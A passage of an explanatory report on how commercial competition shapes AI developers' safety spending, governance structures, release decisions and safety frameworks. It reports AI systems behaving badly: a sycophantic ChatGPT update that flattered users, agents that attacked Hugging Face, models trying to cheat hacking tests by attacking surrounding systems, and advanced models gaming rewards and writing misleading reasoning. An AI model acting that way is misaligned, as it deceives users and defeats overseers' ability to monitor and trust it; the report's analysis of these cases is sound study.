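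The team did not get even that, according to unnamed sources in Kahn's (2024) Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*. The sources said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike made the complaint before he took a job at Anthropic, a rival.

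Absolute figures can also mislead. The 200,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI reported for one part of its red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra would cost around $400,000 at $2 an hour for an A100 chip. OpenAI takes in that much revenue in less than five minutes. The full cost of the safety work was certainly much higher, but a reader cannot tell from this figure whether safety received 1% of OpenAI's resources or 10%.

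Unlike research, monitoring costs more as sales grow, because every task a customer gives an agent is another task to check. A developer with thin margins therefore has a constant reason to check less. In September, Altman acknowledged that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have "significant costs" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*), but said they were worth paying.

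### Who can overrule investors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted unusual legal structures that limit what investors can make them do. Google and Meta have not.

| Developer | Who elects the directors | Who can stop a release, apart from management |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven, and the founders control the vote on the other three | The board, most of whose members the Trust can replace |
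| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation elects all of them | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Shareholders of Alphabet, where two founders hold most of the votes | Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | Meta's board |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its IPO, gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty protects directors who accept lower profits for safety, but it doesn't require them to do so. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the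 duty, so being harmed by a model doesn't give someone the right to.

Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Buyers of ordinary shares split the other 49.9%, and the prospectus warns that they generally cannot change the outcome of a vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest backers, hold shares that normally carry no vote. The special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

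This is a strong defence against outside shareholders, but it does much less to restrain the founders, who have a financial interest of their own. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO valuation, but has pledged to give away 80% of that. The Trust's members have no financial stake, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a global health charity. Before the IPO, loops (2026) pointed out in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that the agreement governing the Trust was not public.

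It is also unclear who at Anthropic would decide whether to release a dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit rule giving this decision to the board. The Trust could replace most of the directors after a bad decision, but that would be a slow way to stop a release.

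OpenAI's structure allows a more direct check on releases. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general allows the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the decision.

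The Foundation also has a great deal to lose from a halt. It owns 26% of the business, a stake worth about $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking from investors. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

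Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations, but their founders can outvote all other shareholders, much as Anthropic's can. Zuckerberg could delay a Meta model for a year and investors could not vote to stop it. Neither company has a separate body with a duty to put safety first when the founders do not. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

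Even a board with full legal authority over a company cannot easily use its powers if employees and investors are ready to leave. OpenAI's nonprofit board had such authority when it fired Altman in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors responsible left. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to a concern about safety, so this was not simply a case of profit overriding safety.

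Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued over its move away from its original nonprofit form. A jury rejected the $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict left the new structure in place but did not establish that it protects the public. It also left enforcement mainly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had negotiated the conditions for the restructuring. A few weeks later, a judge dismissed a separate case in which xAI accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets, according to Stempel (2026) in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*.

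Investors without votes can still refuse to buy shares. Before Anthropic's IPO, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that its public benefit status might lead some of them to value it less. Any such discount did not prevent a record sale. Perhaps investors don't expect the founders to give up much profit for safety, and the prospectus gave them some reason to think so. In Mowshowitz's reading, it plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and treats slowing development as something the whole industry should do together.

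### The update that flattered users

Commercial pressure also affects models through the measures staff use to judge them. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised poor ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

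In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how an update made its model more sycophantic. The company uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the model could score higher by being more agreeable. The new signal also weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

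The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gives a small group of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of other users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the vague warning from a few testers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

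In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users who had the new version in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. The team responsible for the model's tone had tried it and thought something was wrong, but the performance figures outweighed the team's concern.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after release. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

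OpenAI used its customers' approval as a measure of quality, and in this case approval rose while quality fell. No investor asked for a flattering chatbot, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a rival's launch hurried the decision. The quick reversal is some evidence that bad publicity restrains developers. But the flattery was so crude that users posted examples of it as jokes, and a milder version might have raised approval just as much without anyone noticing.

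Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. A newer and safer model was not connecting with users, and one of the goals in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company could pursue a target like that by making its product more useful or by making it more flattering.

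### Advertising

Brockman's memo of December 2026 demoted weekly users to a "proxy metric", because users don't bring in money just by using the product. Revenue from those who don't pay increasingly comes from advertisements. In 2024, Altman described advertising as a last resort. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by December its spokesman had told the Wall Street Journal that the advertising business was "scaling rapidly", as Landymore reports.

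In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and that it would not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it. It said it would show advertisements only to adults on its free and cheapest plans, and not next to sensitive subjects such as health or politics. OpenAI argues that advertising funds access for people who cannot afford a subscription, which is a serious argument for a product with 1.2 billion weekly users.

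The promise about answers covers only the most obvious danger. A chatbot can give honest answers about advertised products and still earn more if people talk to it more often. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the plan, argued in *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* (2026) that the first advertisements would probably follow the company's principles, but advertising would give the company a growing incentive to override them. Hitzig also worried about what people confide in chatbots, including medical fears and religious beliefs. Outsiders would find it hard to check a promise not to optimise for time spent, since a company could set a target for daily users without breaking the promise, and this could have much the same effect.

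In *Claude is a space to think* (2026), Anthropic promised that Claude would carry no sponsored links and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It publicised the promise during the Super Bowl with commercials that mocked chatbots with advertisements. Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had already said that it would not insert advertisements into answers in the way they showed. Anthropic gives up less revenue by making this promise than OpenAI would, because it earns most of its money from businesses. Anthropic also said that it might change the policy and would explain its reasons if it did.

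Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google had no plans to put advertisements in its Gemini assistant, but the company was already placing them alongside AI answers in its search engine. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements to show them on Facebook and Instagram. Both companies have large advertising businesses that can subsidise a free assistant for years, so they can more easily promise to keep it free of advertisements than a company that is losing money.

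### Whether revenue pays for safety

Developers reply that revenue also makes safety work possible. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some problems appear only in the most capable models, that training those models is expensive, and that a company at the frontier can influence the rest of the industry.

The claim about influence has some support. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and within days Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The same proposal from a university would probably not have had that effect. Still, Huamani and Chan quote Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution as saying that until companies make such commitments firm and public, the arrangement remains voluntary and under company control.

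There is less evidence that money earned from products reaches safety research. A developer whose revenue grows can spend more on safety research even if the share falls, and Astra's system card describes tests that a small company could not afford. But the same revenue pays for capability research, which may increase the danger faster than the extra safety work reduces it. OpenAI's superalignment team failed to get the chips it sought while the company's revenue was growing quickly. To judge the argument, outsiders would need to know how each developer has divided its computing power between safety and other work over several years.

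*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) presents the pessimistic view. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that investment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the leading companies should stop using their computing power to improve their models. That would slow them down, but it would also deprive them of the product improvements their investors are paying for.

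Anthropic was richer than OpenAI but no more willing to slow down alone. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and it had enough in reserve to survive a long delay. Yet Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone and predicting that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. OpenAI, with much less room in its budget, held Astra back for several weeks after the Hugging Face incident. This suggests that a shortage of money may not be the main obstacle to caution, though two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

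## Release decisions and safety promises under competition

Developers often release models within days of each other, so timing alone is weak evidence that one of them hurried because of another. Better evidence comes from company documents that cite competition as a reason and from staff who took part in the decision. This evidence is strongest for changes to developers' safety promises and weaker for cuts in testing. In 2026, some developers also held back despite close rivals.

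### ChatGPT and Google's response

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives had worried a rival would release a chatbot first. Anthropic's decision therefore delayed popular chatbots by a few months at most, and OpenAI got the first-mover advantage.

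Siegler (2026) recalls in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google was unprepared, although it had developed much of the underlying technology. Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public, and executives told staff that mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. In December 2022 Google's managers declared a "code red". A month later the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews of new products.

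Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that some employees had asked the company not to launch it, and that one had called Bard "a pathological liar". Few other cases are as well documented, because a Google presentation made within weeks of a rival's launch recorded a decision to accept more risk.

### Shorter testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing it and making it safer before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was now giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models. Some had less than a week to test the o3 model. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed competition. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also reported that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

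The Decoder noted that the reports appeared shortly before OpenAI revised its safety framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gave a different reason for changing how it tested. It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up. Under the new framework, every covered model goes through these tests, and experts investigate further if the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, wants more evidence.

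Automation can fit more testing into fewer days, so a shorter testing period is not always worse. But automated tests work best for dangers that the developer already knows how to measure. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

The reporting does not support a precise figure for how much testing time has fallen across the industry, because it compares a few models from one company and relies mostly on anonymous testers. Calculating an average requires knowing when testing started and ended for each model, and what the testers did in that time. People sometimes repeat that testing time fell by 40 to 60%, but that figure is not reliable without such measurements.

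### Missing system cards and a second code red

Three large developers published system cards late or not at all for models they released in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published its card three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later.

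In 2023, Google and OpenAI both told the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. The promise covered only models more powerful than any already available, so OpenAI had a reasonable defence for releasing GPT-4.1 without a report. Google's defence for Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker, because that model was among the best in the world when it appeared.

Competition may have caused these lapses. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all released major models in the six weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. But the timing does not prove that competition was the cause, and neither Google nor OpenAI gave it as a reason. A late card prevents outsiders from checking the developer's tests while people are already using the model. It does not prove that the developer skipped tests, because the developer may have finished them and been slow to write them up.

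In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests. Within two weeks, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. In a memo, he told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to postpone other projects, including advertising and shopping agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and its system card on December 11.

The memo is good evidence that a rival's launch changed OpenAI's priorities, but not that OpenAI cut safety work, since the postponed projects in the published accounts were commercial. An executive told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months. Outsiders cannot tell whether the code red brought GPT-5.2's release forward or only made a planned release look like a response.

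### Permission to relax safeguards

A competitor clause lets a developer relax a safeguard when rivals do not apply it. OpenAI added one to its safety framework in April 2025. The framework has two levels of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a "High" model, which makes existing threats significantly worse. For a "Critical" model, which could create a new kind of threat, it needs safeguards during development as well.

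OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to prove it.

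Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. OpenAI's reasoning is sound in one respect, because a filter on its own model prevents less harm if anyone can use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack. The filter would still annoy honest users.

The argument is weaker when several developers use it. Suppose one careless developer creates a 10% chance of catastrophe, and each of five others would add one percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk from 10% to about 15%, which is another example of the hazard externality. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage by requiring its safeguards to stay better than the careless developer's, but that developer still determines how far OpenAI's safeguards can fall.

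Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also had a competitor clause, in a footnote. If a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because doing so would add little to the risk. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to act, but unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay safer than the rival. By mid-2025, both companies' policies therefore allowed them to weaken safeguards in response to a competitor, though OpenAI's set stricter conditions.

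### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first developer to publish a safety framework. The framework's best-known feature was a promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. In the May 2025 version, the promise concerned the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections meant to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing a dangerous model. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed this standard, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

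In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with a less demanding one. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay a model in some situations if the model is very capable, which means roughly that it could double the usual pace of AI progress.

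| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the competitor clause | No promise to delay |

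The last row describes the kind of race that economists worry about most. If Anthropic goes ahead in that situation mainly because rivals pose the danger anyway, it must publish its reasoning and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, though neither is required to refuse.

Anthropic justified the change in the policy by arguing that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These statements are unusually direct evidence that competition weakened a safety promise.

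However, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It was preparing for a future cost, and its experience until then had been fairly good. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. (In the same month it had narrowed the security standard, so that it no longer had to defend against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger from such people was small at that level of capability.)

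Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, but slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. One company might also be unable to implement some future safeguards alone. The research institute RAND says security that could stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A company without rivals would face these problems too, but it could wait for solutions.

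The economic models give little support to the prediction that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. In Gan's model, caution by a single developer still makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals respond to a credible promise by slowing down too, so Anthropic would have given up something valuable by weakening its own promise. Neither model accounts for Anthropic's main argument, that a company may need the best AI models to do the best safety research.

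The new promises would help most where each developer would wait if it expected the others to wait, as in the middle row of the table based on Choi and colleagues' model. Anthropic has in effect promised to be careful if everyone else is. But it requires strong evidence that every close rival is being careful, and a single careless developer would release it from the promise.

Critics focused on the loss of a firm barrier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He adds in a companion post that the policy requires nothing before a release. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the most significant so far.

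In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Tegmark blamed AI companies for creating the race they now complained about, arguing that they had spent years stalling regulation that would have bound them all. He thought all of them had given in to their incentives, but singled out Anthropic because it had talked most about safety. The revision coincided with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but neither the policy nor the announcement connects the two.

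Anthropic has since changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several more times. In April it added a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its promises do not cover, and this wording was still in the policy in July 2026. Anthropic described the addition as mostly a clarification. A more substantial change lets the Trust demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

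Another change makes the threshold for a very capable model harder to reach. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it enough to keep the overall pace constant. It argues that progress might well continue at that pace instead of accelerating. This may be right, but the threshold also determines when Anthropic's promises to delay apply, and the company redefined it while its models were improving quickly.

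### Paused training and limited releases

OpenAI kept a stricter rule than Anthropic for the most dangerous models. Its 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself decided what was adequate, so it could end the halt by writing a new standard and meeting it. The rule came into use on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical for hacking.

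OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, as its framework required. This may have been the first time a frontier developer had slowed one of its own models because of hacking risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and smaller training runs went ahead while the largest one stayed on hold. OpenAI moved safety research to its more secure systems first, so other work waited longer.

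Some safety measures require computing power and staff time on an ongoing basis. OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used by that work. Before the Hugging Face incident, it did not monitor all of this work. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to stop the task unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

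OpenAI also tested whether Astra would behave like the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. It gave models very hard hacking exercises and left them a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Before the release, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The company attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running research projects, so the delay may have contributed little to this result.

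OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning, on September 3. It had held GPT-4 back for about six months. A delay of a few weeks now counts as unusual restraint, although OpenAI had also tested Astra before August, and the total testing time is not public.

Siegler lists less flattering explanations for the slowdown. Developers may have wanted to cut spending before selling shares, to keep out smaller competitors through new rules, or to free scarce chips. Saving money is the least convincing explanation for OpenAI, given how much computing power it has already committed to buy. A chip shortage is more plausible, since pausing a training run frees chips for customers. Still, the pause followed a serious security failure, and OpenAI described in detail what it had changed, so concern about another incident is the simplest explanation for much of the pause.

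Anthropic did not match the pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, but neither had stopped development. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but any rival that wants to keep going has an incentive to make the same argument. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive joined the calls for a slowdown.

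The Next Web asked in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* whether OpenAI's restraint would survive commercial pressure. A company can keep a model from most hackers without giving up most of its revenue. OpenAI did this with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic does it with Mythos. Limited release therefore costs developers less revenue than delay, and they can use it even when rivals are close.

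### Models that may never go on sale

Some staff think limited release is no longer enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed their company's strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

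Mills describes two technical reasons for their concern. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, which can include getting around safeguards. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes leave out their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

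Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. Because these employees are anonymous, readers cannot tell how senior they are or how many colleagues agree with them. But the companies did not contradict the employees' main concern in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us", and it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

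Keeping a model inside the company would protect the public from misuse by customers but, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged, would not remove the danger posed by the model itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. The Claude model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis was also unreleased, so a developer can make heavy use of a model it does not sell.

A developer that withholds a model from release loses sales but can still use the model to build the next one. It could appear cautious to customers while developing models as fast as before. Rivals would have to guess how capable its internal models were, and might speed up for fear that those models were far ahead of their own.

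System cards come too late to help with the risks of models in internal use. Anthropic's policy partly fills this gap by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that such a model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already described. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers major agents that the company uses only internally, but OpenAI promises public results only for major deployments.

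Some people at the companies favour a compromise in which developers keep their strongest models in-house and sell products built on them, for example in science. That would let a company earn money from a model without giving customers direct access to it. It would also mean that only the developers could study their most dangerous systems, unless they gave outside researchers access.

### Which safety practices rivals copied

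Anthropic has long argued that competition can also raise standards. If one developer adopts a good safety practice, customers, staff and governments may expect the same of others, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". There is some evidence for this, mostly for practices that are easy to copy.

| Practice | Early adopter | Others that adopted it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta, February 2025 | Some governments began to require one |
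| Promise to stop development without adequate safeguards | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Anthropic made it conditional on rivals in 2026; OpenAI slowed Astra under its version |
| Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic moved to broader risk reports in 2026 |
| Filters against help with biological weapons | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Both still used them in 2026 |

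The reports on capabilities and safeguards are the clearest case of copying. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that these reports parallel Anthropic's and credits Meta's framework for some of the criteria OpenAI uses to choose which dangers to track. OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to acknowledge its rivals if it had worked these out entirely alone.

Anthropic claims that its framework led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with this, although he criticizes the 2026 revision. But Anthropic's policy acknowledges that the idea came from METR, and governments were asking for such documents at the same time. The British government requested safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the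 next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to write one. Anthropic probably made the idea more credible by going first, but it was not the only influence.

Similar timing is even weaker evidence of influence in the case of biological filters. Anthropic says that other companies have built filters similar to its own. It published research on the technique in February 2025, but OpenAI put a filter for biological threats on its models in April, a month before Anthropic's stricter safeguards took effect. Both companies' models were approaching the same danger, so each company might have acted independently.

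What happened to the promise to pause does not fully support either view of competition. Anthropic made the promise first, then weakened it because of its rivals. OpenAI adopted a similar rule within months, kept it, and slowed down a valuable model. If OpenAI borrowed the rule from Anthropic, the race to the top led to that slowdown even after Anthropic had weakened its own promise. But OpenAI acted after its own agents had attacked another company, so the attack may have influenced the decision more than the rule did.

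Under its present policy, if a rival adopts a much better safeguard, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but only if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, and it does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. Developers readily copy each other's safety frameworks because a small team can write one in a few months, whereas a pause stops the work of hundreds of people and gives rivals time to catch up.

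The effects of voluntary measures are harder to establish than who copied them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those companies accepted the burden of extra safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. But nobody knows what they would have done without their frameworks, or how many attacks the safeguards prevented. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves faster than evidence about its risks accumulates, so answers may come too late to guide decisions about the models they concern.

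The frameworks' most lasting effect may be on the law. Anthropic argues that they helped shape rules in California, New York and the European Union, which now require frontier developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks. OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the requirements in California and Europe. A developer bound by such a law cannot stop publishing its framework when a rival stops, but it can still weaken many of the promises in it.

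## What unsafe products cost developers: business customers, courts and insurers

Developers have a financial reason to fix some faults, even without a promise or a law. A business whose chatbot gives customers bad advice will pay more for a model that does so less often. People harmed can sue, and insurers can refuse to cover the loss. How much these pressures improve safety depends on who pays for an accident and whether anyone can trace it to a model.

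### When competition pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer, the provider, that supplies a model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. It saves them money, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses customers or pays a penalty. Training the model on more safety data makes these accidents rarer. The cost to a firm of producing one unit, including the cost of accidents, is

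a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents when n is 1, and β measures how quickly that extra cost falls as the data grows. If a is 0.3, b is 0.2 and β is 0.5, one unit of data gives a cost of 0.5, four units give 0.4 and 16 units give 0.35. Each halving of the accident cost takes four times as much data.

The provider first decides how much safety data to train on. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides how much safety data of its own to add, and chooses how much to sell. A firm's own data suits its work better, but the provider's data helps every firm.

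In a numerical example, two firms sell products that are partial substitutes, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). Each has a unit cost of 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.040 per unit of market size. If one firm's safety work cuts its unit cost to 0.4, it can charge less and sell more. Its profit before the cost of that work rises to about 0.064, while its rival's falls to about 0.035. The firm gains 0.024, but the two firms together gain only 0.019, because part of the firm's gain comes out of the rival's profit.

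Now suppose the safety work costs 0.020, more than it is worth to the pair but less than it is worth to one firm. The table gives profits after that cost, calculated from Tsoy's formulas.

| Who does the safety work | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Only the first firm | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Both firms | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Each firm does better by investing in safety, whatever the other does, so both invest and end up slightly poorer than if neither had. The incentives have the same structure as a race to the bottom, but here competition produces more safety than the firms would choose jointly. This is too much safety only from the firms' point of view, since the price falls from 0.70 to 0.64 and customers gain more than five times what the firms lose.

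Adding competitors does not necessarily make products safer, because each firm then sells less and so saves less from a safer model. Going from two firms to five reduces a firm's gain from a small cost cut by about a third, if their products remain just as similar.

The provider has a weaker incentive. In the basic economic model, it bears no accident costs, so it benefits from safety work only if the firms pay higher fees for a safer AI model. If it has the same bargaining power as the firms and charges a flat subscription, it receives half of what its safety work saves them but pays the full cost of the work. If the value of its data for the firms' tasks also grows with the square root of the amount, which is one plausible assumption, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

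The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more safety work. But each bargains alone and would benefit from work the others had paid for, so the provider does less than they would jointly pay for. If the firms make up the shortfall themselves, their products are just as safe, but the industry pays for similar work several times over. If they leave all the safety work to the provider, the shortfall remains.

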